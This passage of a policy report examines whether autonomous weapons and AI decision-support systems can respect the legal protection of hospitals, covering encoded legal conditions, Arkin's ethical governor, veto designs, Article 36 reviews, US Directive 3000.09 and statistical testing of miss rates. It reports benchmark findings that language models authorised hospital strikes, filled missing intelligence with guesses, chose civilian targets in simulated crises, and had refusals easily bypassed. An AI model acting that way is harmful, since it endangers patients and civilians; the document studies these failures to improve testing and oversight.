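| Time was enough | Hours since the warning | How long it takes to investigate and stop the act | What was reasonable, given the danger |
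| Act continues | Whether shots or signals have stopped | Hidden fighters and weapons | Whether a lull is an end or a pause |
| Military objective | Which part of the building the shots or signals come from | What else people use that part for | Whether destroying it offers a definite advantage now |
| Harm not excessive | The blast area of each weapon | How many patients are there, and who will die later for lack of care | Whether the harm is excessive |
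| Precautions taken | Which weapons are available, and how old the images are | Options that nobody has entered | What is feasible |

Software can settle very little of this alone. It can check a list and track time more reliably than a tired officer can. Most of the other entries require facts from inside the building or a value judgment.

When evidence is incomplete, a programmer has to decide how strong it must be before the program treats an unknown condition as true. Suppose the program accepts each condition at 90 per cent confidence. If the seven conditions were independent, all of them would hold only 48 per cent of the time, so the program could approve an attack that was more likely than not to be unlawful. The true figure is higher because the conditions overlap (gunfire from a window is evidence of both a harmful act and a military objective), but the program still needs a threshold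 for all seven together as well as for each one. A threshold also doesn't help with proportionality, because people may agree on the expected deaths and still disagree about whether they are excessive.

### Armed men at the door

Suppose a drone films four men with rifles at the entrance of a hospital on the no-strike list. The footage doesn't show whether they are lawful guards or fighters sheltering inside, so `harmful_act` is unknown. Nobody has sent a warning, so `warning_received` is false, and the program blocks the attack.

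This is the right answer, and the program reaches it without establishing who the men are. Even if an overconfident classifier wrongly labelled them as fighters and set `harmful_act` to true, the program would still block the attack because no warning had been given. The list of unmet conditions also shows staff what to do next, which is to telephone the hospital and ask about the men.

### Fire from the roof

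In a harder case, a machine gun on the hospital's roof began firing at troops at 11:40. At noon the attackers sent the hospital's director a text message describing the gun and setting a deadline of 12:30. The phone network is failing, and nobody has replied. It is now 12:40, and the gun is still firing.

`harmful_act` and `act_continues` are true. `military_objective` and `harm_not_excessive` may both be true for a marksman's shot at the gunners. But `warning_received` is unknown, and so is `time_was_enough`, because the deadline gave people no time if they never heard about it. The program does not authorize the attack, and the attackers have to repeat the warning by loudspeaker or radio and set a new deadline.

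Meanwhile, the gunners may kill some of the troops. On the American view, the troops could fire back at once, so a program that followed this view would need an exception letting them skip the warning when they are under fire, provided they aim only at the position firing on them. Someone would then have to define "under fire", including whether it ends ten seconds or ten minutes after the last burst. Soldiers following a manual can judge this for themselves, but a programmer would have to set an exact time.

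The program also needs a definition of "received". If a warning counts as received only when the hospital replies, the gunners can keep the hospital's protection indefinitely by cutting the phone line. If sending the warning is enough, the attacker could meet the requirement by texting a disconnected number. A sensible rule might count a warning as received once the attacker has sent it through two channels known to reach the hospital. No treaty contains that rule, so whoever writes the program would be creating a minor legal rule.

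### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to encode the laws of war is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call it the most advanced prototype of a system that reasons about everything the law permits. Its constraints come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, according to Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a summary of Arkin's 2009 book of that name. The governor sits between the robot's control software and its weapons, and works in five steps:

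1. The control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is near a medical facility".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. A single match stops the attack.
4. It checks that the rules of engagement require the attack, and stops it if they don't.
5. It tries different weapons and release points, picks the least harmful combination that would still destroy the target, and checks the expected harm against a table of what is tolerable.

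Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, a drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an occupied block of flats to the north and a taxi to the south. The governor rejected one release point for a 500-pound bomb because the damage would have reached the hospital. It found another that spared both buildings, though the bomb might have killed the people in the taxi.

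This is impressive planning, and a collateral damage estimate that searched for alternatives so thoroughly would be useful to any commander. The table of tolerable harm is less convincing. It uses a rating of each target's military necessity from one to five. A rating of one justifies no collateral damage, and a five justifies even a "high" level. Arkin's team described the values as hypothetical, but better values would not solve the problem, because whoever rates a target as a five has largely decided whether an attack is proportionate before the software starts.

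The hospital rule in the demonstration, the most famous attempt at full encoding, repeats the Fourth Geneva Convention's statement that civilian hospitals "may in no circumstances be the object of attack". It omits the next article, which sets out how that protection ends. The rule therefore worked as a plain veto on attacking hospitals and did not include the harder conditions, such as a warning and a reasonable deadline.

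The governor also depends on other software to identify the target correctly and to estimate accurately how certain that identification is. If that software fails to recognize that a school has been converted into a hospital, the governor can approve a strike on it while patients are inside, even if its own logic has no errors.

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher who favours letting machines control weapons under the law, argues instead that the governor may block many lawful attacks, because he expects real wars to produce more situations than anyone can write constraints for. He also objects that it can't learn. For hospitals, that looks more like an advantage, since a rule that changed during a campaign would no longer be the one anyone had tested. Musandu himself would not have the machine judge military necessity or overall proportionality.

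Later work has tied the rules more closely to military practice. In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (2023), Zurek, Kwik and van Engers base their framework on the targeting cycle and specify the legal tests and variables that each stage needs. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, combine components that learn from data with explicit legal knowledge. This division makes sense because nobody can write a rule for what an ambulance looks like, but whether warnings are compulsory is a legal question that a neural network should not be left to work out. The targeting system they describe is still hypothetical. *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experimental check of a formal model of this kind. Such a check can show that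 a program draws the right conclusion from its inputs, but not that the inputs will be accurate in a war.

### A veto and nothing else

Galliott and Scholz propose to encode far less. Scholz also co-authored Devitt and colleagues' work on recognising red crosses. In the weapon that he and Galliott describe, people choose the target in the usual way. The weapon then checks the area it is about to hit for protected symbols, protected locations and signs of surrender. If it detects one that was not anticipated in the order, it abandons the attack and keeps a log for later review. The constraints are few and fixed, and the software never assesses whether an attack is justified.

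Such a weapon needs only the line about the hospital from the procedure above, which avoids almost everything that makes full encoding difficult. It doesn't have to establish who is inside, whether half an hour was a reasonable deadline or how many deaths would be excessive. It also doesn't need a rule on self-defence or on when protection returns.

If a fully encoded system wrongly concludes that a hospital has lost its protection, it can cause an attack that no person would have ordered. A veto can only remove attacks, so even a poor detector does some good as long as crews stay as careful as they would be without it. A false alarm delays the attacker or makes them miss a target, and a missile that turns away needs a safe place to crash. This difference is the best argument for the veto, because an army can adopt it without first trusting the software to make legal decisions. Galliott and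 Scholz think it creates a moral duty for armed forces to fit the veto to weapons now, though they see full encoding as optional and possibly harmful.

They also answer the worry that a force could paint a red cross on an ammunition depot to protect it. This is illegal, and analysts can compare suspicious crosses with the Red Cross's own information. Once people have confirmed that a cross is fake, they can approve the target with that knowledge, and the weapon will not treat the cross as unexpected.

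But the same feature leaves a large gap. If commanders have already approved a hospital as a target, the hospital is not unexpected, and the weapon will attack it. So the veto could have stopped the strike at Kunduz, but not the one at Nasser, where the soldiers knew they were firing at a hospital.

A stricter version would block every attack on a listed hospital until a senior officer lifted the block. The rest of the procedure could then serve as a form the officer must complete first, entering the harmful act, the evidence for it, the time and channel of the warning, the deadline, and the latest sign that the misuse was continuing. The software could check that no field was blank and that the deadline had passed. It couldn't verify that the entries were true, but an officer who invented a warning would leave a signed record that a court or an inspector could later compare with the hospital's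 phone log. Even this would improve on the American procedure for changing a site's status, which requires no record of a warning.

A veto does not protect a hospital that is on no list and that the sensor fails to identify. Interference with the sensor is also a problem, because an army that jams every drone over a town also jams the ones flying towards its hospital. Galliott and Scholz underestimate this problem when they argue that the veto is not needed where someone attacks the sensor in self-defence, because a humanitarian site would not behave that way.

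The second problem is nearby strikes. A veto that covers only the aim point would allow a 2,000-pound bomb on the building across the street, as at Gandhi Hospital. Extending it to the whole blast area would make it stricter than the rule of proportionality. Armed forces would object, though it may restrict them less than it seems. A ban on 2,000-pound bombs within 1,000 feet of Gaza's 36 hospitals would cover about ten square kilometres, or 3 per cent of the territory. The ban would be considerably more restrictive if it included clinics or if the enemy moved into the protected areas.

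Finally, people can override it. Arkin's design requires two keys to change the stored laws of war, but a government could hold both.

### Language models as legal advisers

A language model can produce a legal opinion from the text of the treaty and a description of the scene, without anyone writing the conditions in code. Recent tests show that models describe the law fairly well but apply it less well.

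Models can recognise blatant crimes. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 requests for help with violations, such as targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent, and the best refused over 98 per cent. However, the requests stated their purpose openly, whereas a staff officer asking about a hospital will describe a command post. Vals AI's tests in November 2026 also showed that users can easily get round refusals.

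Models can also recite the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the American law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics rules. Average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent. One question describes a target whose destruction offers a significant advantage and will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer only restates the rules of proportionality and precaution. The question doesn't ask whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which a commander would need to know.

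Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to that in *WARBENCH*. They turned 136 episodes from wars since 1945 into detailed scenarios, removed the names, and had nine models write a plan of attack for each. Military lawyers broke the relevant law into checklists, and a panel of three language models scored the plans against them. The table shows the best model of each type. Compliance is the share of legal constraints that the plans respected, and recognition is the share that the model mentioned.

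| Model | Type | Compliance | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Commercial | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Large open model | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Small enough for a laptop | 38.5% | 30.2% |

The two columns move together, and Li and colleagues conclude that models break the law mostly because they fail to detect that it applies. Attacks on protected sites made up 27 per cent of all violations. The small models often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. These are the models most likely to fit on a drone, and compressing them further reduced their compliance, in one case from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. Even after compression, that model took about 17 seconds to reach a decision.

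In one scenario, rebels hold a six-storey office building that shares a courtyard with a maternity hospital sheltering more than 800 people. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a plan that discussed proportionality at length and forbade tanks from firing explosive shells at the building, in case it collapsed onto the hospital. But the plan also ordered snipers to shoot the fuel cans on rebel vehicles, without accounting for the danger to the hospital. Li and colleagues point out that vehicles parked in the courtyard could have exploded beside the wards.

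The models' handling of uncertainty is more worrying for hospitals. When Li and colleagues removed much of the information from a scenario, the models usually built a plan around whatever was left, such as the number of troops, instead of becoming cautious or requesting more information. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, saw its score for tactical quality fall from 0.84 to 0.48 when 40 per cent of the intelligence was contradictory. Li and colleagues don't report how legal compliance changed under these conditions. But a system that fills gaps with guesses does the opposite of the procedure above, where every gap blocks the attack.

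*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises in which three models acted as governments at war. All three chose civilian targets. One averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and another 0.90. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as the crises went on, and the average score for expected harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A legal adviser that became more tolerant of harm during a campaign would be dangerous, but human advisers may do the same, and the study had no human players for comparison.

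None of these studies tested the newest models, which would probably do better. Drinkall's models are from 2025 or earlier, and Li and colleagues ran theirs in January and February 2026. Li and colleagues' scoring is also imperfect, because all three models on the scoring panel were among the nine tested. Opinio Juris notes that armed forces have adopted language models much faster than anyone has learned to test them for this work.

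Reasoning step by step before answering improved models' compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. When Li and colleagues had models judge whether plans were lawful, the models agreed with human experts in 71.1 per cent of cases without help and 88.9 per cent with the experts' checklist. The checklist's effect may be the most useful result, though the sample was only 27 scenarios, so the size of the gain is uncertain. It still suggests a narrower job for a language model, which could read the file on a proposed strike and report which conditions have no evidence behind them. Fixed code could then block the attack until a person had supplied the missing evidence.

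### Can anyone make the judgement in advance?

Those who think the rules can be encoded usually compare the robot to a soldier. In a paper for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Arkin writes that commanders define the mission for both, and that both must then follow the rules, which soldiers learn in training and programmers encode in the robot. Soldiers often break the laws of war, so he thinks even an imperfect robot would be worth having if it broke them less often. Zurek and colleagues add that commanders already work through a fixed series of assessments before using force, which gives programmers a structure to follow.

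Some lawyers are also trying to write law that software can execute. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI agents, including autonomous weapons, and attaching legal instruments to them. Software would evaluate these instruments at the moment of each act, using the law then in force. The paper lists defence use among the limits of its design and empirical validation among the open questions.

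Others doubt that the law can be written as code at all but expect armed forces to use algorithms anyway. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (2022) that decision-support software will reach the battlefield before killer robots. She expects armed forces to want predictions of whether someone is holding a weapon in a hostile pose, or whether an attack would be proportionate, even if coders cannot embed the law directly. Galliott and Scholz, who do not oppose military AI, think that machine reasoning about everything the law permits, including proportionality, is likely to run into difficulty and could introduce fatal errors.

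Better software would ease much of this disagreement, but it would not settle whether the law requires human judgement. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, find that states and experts read the law in two ways. On one reading, the law regulates effects, so any mixture of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. On the other, it also requires people to make certain evaluations. If the second reading is right, a machine that always reached the same answer as a good commander would still not satisfy the law.

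Boulanin and colleagues also ask how long before an attack people may make the evaluations the law requires. This seems the more practical question, because every encoded rule is a judgement that someone made earlier. Suppose that on Monday a commander decides how much damage to a hospital would be excessive, and a programmer enters the figure. On Wednesday, shelling closes the city's two other hospitals, and their patients move to the remaining one. Monday's figure is now far too high, but the program still uses it. A commander who reviewed each strike might notice. A system without that review would need limits that expire after a day or so, and an automatic suspension whenever a nearby hospital closes.

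## What tests would show that a system complies?

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state must do this before using the weapon, and must also check any rules that programmers have built into it. A weapon that cannot recognise a makeshift hospital may be lawful against ships at sea but unlawful in a besieged town, so a review can end in limits on use instead of a ban. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, suggests that reviewers who cannot get good enough evidence about an AI system might restrict it to defence, to predictable surroundings or to constant human control.

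Few states appear to carry out this duty. More than 170 have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons. Those that do usually keep the results secret. According to a Red Cross commentary quoted by the ICRC (2006), states must set up internal procedures for these reviews, and other parties to the Protocol can ask about those procedures. An outsider might therefore learn that a state has a procedure without learning the results of its reviews.

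The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Its reviews cover only weapons and weapon systems, whereas Article 36 also covers "means of warfare". Buchan argues that this term includes decision-support systems such as Israel's Lavender, because they help identify whom to attack, even though people make the final decision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This is the better approach for hospitals. The missiles at Minab flew where planners had sent them, so a review of the missile alone would have found nothing wrong.

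Lawyers who review a weapon depend on test results. Buchan warns that a good record without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". Enough trials can rule out luck, but only for the conditions tested. An explanation is useful mainly because it gives some basis for predicting how the system will behave in other conditions.

### Current American rules

Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, distinguish three American checks on an autonomous weapon. Lawyers decide whether anyone could use it lawfully, senior officials decide whether it meets Pentagon policy, and testers establish what it can do. The policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It also requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, though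 the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive sets no maximum error rate for hospitals or anything else. Officials must reduce "unintended engagements" to "acceptable levels", and one under secretary oversees minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The directive covers only weapon systems, which leaves out most software that proposes targets. Weapons that strike only targets an operator has selected need testing but not the senior review.

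Another problem is that the definition of an unintended engagement can exclude strikes on misidentified buildings. It covers force against people or objects that commanders "did not intend to be the targets", as well as unacceptable collateral damage. The planners at Minab intended to hit the building but were wrong about what it was, so a tester who followed the definition literally could record a strike like that as a success. For hospitals, testers should count an error whenever the attackers would have held fire if they had known the building's true use.

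Little is public about how the senior review works in practice. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department had still disclosed little about which weapons had gone through it.

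Since the defence act for fiscal 2024, the Pentagon has had to report changes to the directive to Congress within 30 days, and a later act requires a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The act for fiscal 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers under the directive, as set out in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. The same act orders a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI. That framework could eventually cover the decision-support software that the directive leaves out.

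On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive within 90 days in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI, but it also calls for standard test methods within 120 days and, if Congress funds it, an AI test range. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Pentagon to ask how it would limit the risks of any revision that "compresses" testing (Gallego 2026). On 23 September, almost three weeks after the deadline for the rewrite, Wood and Hamilton still described the senior review in its 2023 form.

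The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the review into law. Its draft defence act for fiscal 2027 largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democratic senators (Coons and Reed, 2026). According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft specifies test criteria and requires records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, as well as a central store of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would judge whether systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, and stricter criteria will achieve little if the office has too few staff to apply them.

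### Testing people, data and software together

A weapon or model that passes its own tests can still fail in use. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and the lawyer Jessica Dorsey argue in Opinio Juris that testers should evaluate the whole workflow: the model, its data and screens, the operators, the command structure and the speed at which outputs become decisions. They point out that AI companies mostly test models in calm, fixed conditions, often to compare them with competitors' models. The tests that decide whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover the law of war. Shoker and Dorsey want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law, so that the public does not have to find evidence of harm afterwards.

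A test of the software alone can't show how many hospitals the whole workflow would miss, because reviewers can add errors or correct them. Suppose software flags 95 per cent of the hospitals among proposed targets, and hurried reviewers wrongly dismiss one correct flag in ten. The workflow then misses 14.5 per cent of hospitals, almost three times the software's own rate of 5 per cent. More careful reviewers might instead catch some of the hospitals that the software missed.

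Testing the whole system with its operators is expensive, and the tests may have to be repeated, because a result for one combination of people, software and pace may not hold for another, and a force at war changes all three. Component tests are therefore still useful as a first stage. A model that misses half the hospitals in a set of photographs can be rejected without an exercise involving trained staff. Even a good test falls short of strict proof, since it can show only that the error rate is probably below some figure in stated conditions. Showing a lower rate requires more trials.

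### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system misses each hospital with probability p, and testers try it on n hospitals that are independent of one another. The chance that it misses none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does miss none, the testers can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, every value of p that would have made such a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies:

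```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n        (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

A run of 100 trials without a miss therefore shows only that the miss rate is below about 3 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a miss, about 4,700 with one miss, or about 6,300 with two. If Gaza's 36 hospitals are treated as a sample of hospitals in general, a system that correctly identified all of them could still have a miss rate of almost 8 per cent.

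Testers cannot get 3,000 independent trials by photographing 30 hospitals 100 times each. Pictures of the same hospital show the same roof, courtyard and neighbours, so software that recognises or misses the hospital in one picture will probably do the same in most of the others. A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of images per hospital and r is the correlation between results for two images of the same hospital. The 3,000 images would count as about 59 independent trials if the correlation were 0.5, and as 30 if it were perfect. With 59 trials, a test with no misses would show only that the miss rate is below about 5 per cent.

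Even different hospitals may not be fully independent test cases. A health ministry may have built dozens to the same plan, and one satellite may have photographed a whole city on the same clear morning. The best sample would come from many cities, climates and wars. It must also exclude every hospital in the training data, since the software may have memorised them.

The bound applies only to the mix of hospitals in the test. A clean run on 3,000 large, intact city hospitals provides almost no information about clinics in basements. Testers who want a figure for each kind of hospital need a separate sample of each, and for some kinds there may not be 3,000 examples anywhere. Even if each of the 790 or more incidents that damaged health facilities in 2025 supplied a usable and independent test site, a clean run would lower the bound only to about 1 in 260. For damaged and makeshift hospitals,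 300 examples and a bound of 1 in 100 is a more realistic aim.

### What an error rate means in a campaign

In a campaign with thousands of targets, a system with a low error rate can still fail to screen out several hospitals. The next two examples use invented figures for the error rates and the share of hospitals because nobody has published the real ones.

In Illustration A, software checks 13,000 proposed targets, about as many as American forces struck in Iran in 38 days, and 65 of them are hospitals. If the software misses 5 per cent of the hospitals, about three would get through the check (65 × 0.05 = 3.25). If it missed 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 6 per cent.

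Illustration B is about false alarms. Suppose software checks 1,000 proposed targets, five of which are hospitals. It catches 95 per cent of hospitals and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other targets as hospitals.

| | Hospitals | Other targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 4.75 | 19.9 | 24.65 |

Only about one in five flagged targets is a hospital (4.75 ÷ 24.65 = 19 per cent), even though the software classifies 98 per cent of all targets correctly. False alarms outnumber correct warnings because far more of the targets are not hospitals.

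Checking 25 flags at ten minutes each would take one analyst about four hours, a modest workload for finding four or five hospitals among 1,000 targets. The greater danger is that an analyst who has just seen four false alarms will dismiss the fifth flag without looking properly. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2 per cent would make about 70 per cent of flags correct, which may save hospitals even if the software catches no more of them.

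### A programme of tests

Kate Conroy, who worked under the name Devitt on detecting red crosses, told a Red Cross conference in 2024 that weapons could comply better with the law if their tests measured what the law requires. Conroy (2024) said in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the lack of investment and interest is a bigger obstacle than the technology. The table sets out possible tests of this kind for hospitals.

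| Test | What a good result would show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked, damaged and makeshift hospitals, mixed with similar buildings | Miss and false-alarm rates for each kind | Performance on kinds that nobody thought to include |
| Outdated and wrong records, planted by the testers | Whether the system detects conflicts between sources | How many real records are wrong |
| Disputed cases of lost protection, scored by lawyers | Whether the system finds the conditions that lack evidence | What is happening inside a real hospital |
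| Lost communications | Whether the system stops when it cannot check a target | How often an enemy will succeed in jamming it |
| Trained operators at wartime speed | The joint error rate of people and software | How the same people behave under fire |
| Silent trials beside human teams | Error rates on real wartime data | How people would react to the software's output |
| Rechecks after every update | Whether known cases have got worse | New faults outside the test set |
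| Strike logs and published error reports | How often the system fails in use | Strikes that nobody reports or investigates |

The first test should ideally use pictures of hospitals from wars that have ended, because a collection of pictures of working basement hospitals would be a target list. After a war, medical organisations could confirm which buildings held patients and when. The test set also needs barracks, offices and half-ruined flats that look like hospitals, or the false-alarm rate will be meaningless. Simulated images can fill gaps, but a good score on them may only show that the software has learned how the simulator renders rubble.

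To test whether the system catches wrong records, testers could take real files and falsely label a school or clinic as military, the kind of error that occurred at Minab. The system passes if it detects that the label conflicts with the latest image and suspends the target. To find out how common such errors are, the armed force has to audit its own database. If staff check 300 randomly chosen records and find them all correct, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent. An audit of the no-strike list would find wrong entries but not missing ones. To find missing entries, staff have to check whether each hospital in an outside source, such as a health ministry's register, is on the list.

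The disputed cases would test a procedure like the one in the previous section, in which a missing condition blocks the attack. Each lawyer on the panel should answer independently, and the panel should include both lawyers who accept the American view of self-defence and lawyers who follow the Red Cross's. Where nearly all of them agree, testers can score the system as right or wrong. Where they split, there is no correct answer, and the system should identify the disputed point and refer it to a person. Pairs of scenarios that differ in a single fact are especially useful. For example, if the hospital's director received the warning in one version but the phone line was dead in the other, the system's output should change because of that difference.

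Directive 3000.09 already sets a standard for what a weapon must do when it loses communications. If it cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander set, it must stop or get further input from an operator, and without a radio link it can only stop. Testers should cut the link at different moments, send false satellite-navigation signals and let the stored no-strike list expire. They should run the same tests on decision-support systems, because staff may keep using old data without realising it. Such failures can be ordinary, as the loss of the Kunduz gunship's electronics shows.

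The test with operators takes the most work, mainly because hospitals are rare among targets. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, so a realistic test would include about one hospital in 200 targets. Showing operators 300 hospitals at that rate would require 60,000 targets and, at ten minutes each, 10,000 hours of work. At one hospital in 20, the total falls to 1,000 hours, which 50 analysts could finish in 20 hours each, but the results would probably overstate their performance. A sensible compromise is to run most of the test at the higher rate and a smaller part at the realistic one, to see how much performance drops. The test should also use many analysts, because if only three people reviewed the 300 hospitals, the results would mostly reflect the skill of those three.

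In a silent trial, the software runs during a real campaign but the people choosing targets do not see its output. If the software flags a building, an independent officer can review the flag after the team has recorded its decision and stop the strike if necessary, without invalidating the comparison. The main limitation is the small number of hospitals. A campaign like the one in Illustration A would supply only 65, enough to show a miss rate below about 4.5 per cent if the software caught all of them. A hospital that both the team and the software missed may never appear in the results.

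A test result applies only until the system is next updated. Wood and Hamilton explain that armed forces have good reasons to retrain models on current data from the war, that small changes to this data can change a model's behaviour considerably, and that full testing can take longer than building the next version. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies to review systems during development. This should catch faults earlier, when they are cheaper to fix, but advisers who helped shape a system should not also decide whether it passes.

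Lawyers disagree about when a change requires a new legal review. Buchan would require one only after a material change, while Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Testing can be more frequent than legal review under either approach, because the image and record tests can run automatically overnight after every update. The trials with operators need repeating only if the new version's flags differ noticeably from the old one's. The force should keep using the last approved version while the new one is being tested. Testers also have to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly, because developers who see the same test often enough will end up tuning the software to it.

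Logs are needed after deployment. For each strike, a useful log would record the aim point, the versions of the software and the no-strike list, any flag, who overrode it and why, and any warning to a hospital. A public report could give totals without revealing locations: targets proposed, hospitals flagged, flags overridden, strikes carried out and hospitals hit. Readers would need these totals to judge whether two hospitals hit in a year was a low or high rate.

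*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, argues that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should trigger a temporary suspension of the system in similar missions, an independent review and a public explanation. It borrows the idea of an "error budget" from software companies, which stop releasing new features once a service has failed more often than agreed. The budget can be based on test results. Suppose a system has passed a test for a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, then misses one hospital in a campaign with 65 hospitals among the proposed targets. If the claimed rate were true, the chance of any miss would be at most about 6 per cent, so even one is a good reason to suspend the system and test it again. An armed force at war will resist this rule, and it would be easier to enforce if commanders had agreed the threshold beforehand.

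### Measuring the human baseline

Supporters of autonomous targeting systems often argue that the systems need only do better than people. Testing whether they do requires knowing how often people wrongly target hospitals. That rate cannot be calculated from past strikes, because investigators rarely establish why a hospital was hit, and armed forces do not publish how many hospitals their staff considered and correctly rejected as targets.

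In an experiment, testers could assign the same set of targets at random to trained teams working without the software and to similar teams working with it, and also run the software alone. All three would get the same images, records and time. The comparison has to include false alarms as well as missed hospitals.

Testing whether software misses fewer hospitals than humans do takes many trials. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 10 to 5 per cent, the software and the human group must each be tested on about 430 hospitals. Detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent takes about 4,700 each. Using the same hospitals for both groups reduces these numbers somewhat, because some of the variation between hospitals then cancels out. When errors are rare, it may be impossible to test directly whether software halves the human rate.

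When testers compare targeting software with a human team, the choice of team can decide the result. Software can much more easily outperform three tired analysts with an old list and 90 seconds for each target than a full team with current images, a no-strike list on the screen and a phone number for the hospital. Testers should compare the software with both teams, to learn whether it would improve on what the force does now and whether the force could get the same improvement by hiring people. If they used only the tired team, an armed force could make its software look better by cutting staff, and the Pentagon has already cut most of its civilian-protection specialists.

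Hitting fewer hospitals than human crews do also does not establish compliance, since a weapon can outperform a careless crew and still attack unlawfully. Shoker and Dorsey point out that when technology makes extra precautions feasible, it can raise the legal standard for judging an attack. If software can check every target against current images in seconds, a commander who skips the check will find it harder to argue that the check was not feasible.

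### What armed forces have published

No armed force has published a miss rate for hospitals, either for people or for machines. The closest American figures, from the Pentagon's 2024 comparison of Maven with human analysts, cover objects in general. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified the time saving the Pentagon reports for its civilian-environment assistant. The Vals AI tests are public, but they mostly measured willingness to pick targets.

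The Pentagon could change some of this without new experiments by releasing the error rates, sample sizes and test conditions from trials it has already run, while keeping the images and the sensors' technical details secret. The Senate's draft would require the Pentagon to share details of its AI safety tests with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Members could then ask how many different hospitals the tests included and how many the system missed.

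## Should such weapons be kept away from places where hospitals may be?

No armed force has published how often its systems fail to recognize hospitals, so governments have to decide where to allow autonomous weapons without that figure. The Red Cross, campaigners and many states want to ban any weapon that people cannot adequately understand or control. The Red Cross would also confine the remaining autonomous weapons to places without civilians. The United States and Russia oppose a binding treaty for now, and some scholars expect better sensors to spare more hospitals than a ban would.

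### What the Red Cross would restrict

The ICRC's position paper of October 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues*, points out that the person who activates any autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. That person must therefore judge in advance whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, anywhere it operates and for as long as it is active. The ICRC thinks a person can do this only if tight limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. The last column of the table applies the ICRC's proposals to hospitals.

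| Proposed limit | The ICRC's reason | Effect on hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships | Their legal status seldom changes between activation and strike | Nobody could set an autonomous weapon to attack a hospital, even one that had lost its protection |
| Only places without civilians or civilian objects | Civilians nearby make the expected harm hard to assess in advance | Rules out nearly every town |
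| Short duration and a small area | Circumstances have less time and room to change | Less chance that a clinic opens or an ambulance arrives unnoticed |
| Few strikes per activation | The user can foresee the effects | One wrong target description could not cause dozens of strikes |
| A person able to supervise and switch off the weapon, or self-destruction where that is not feasible | Attackers must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Someone could act on a call from the hospital |

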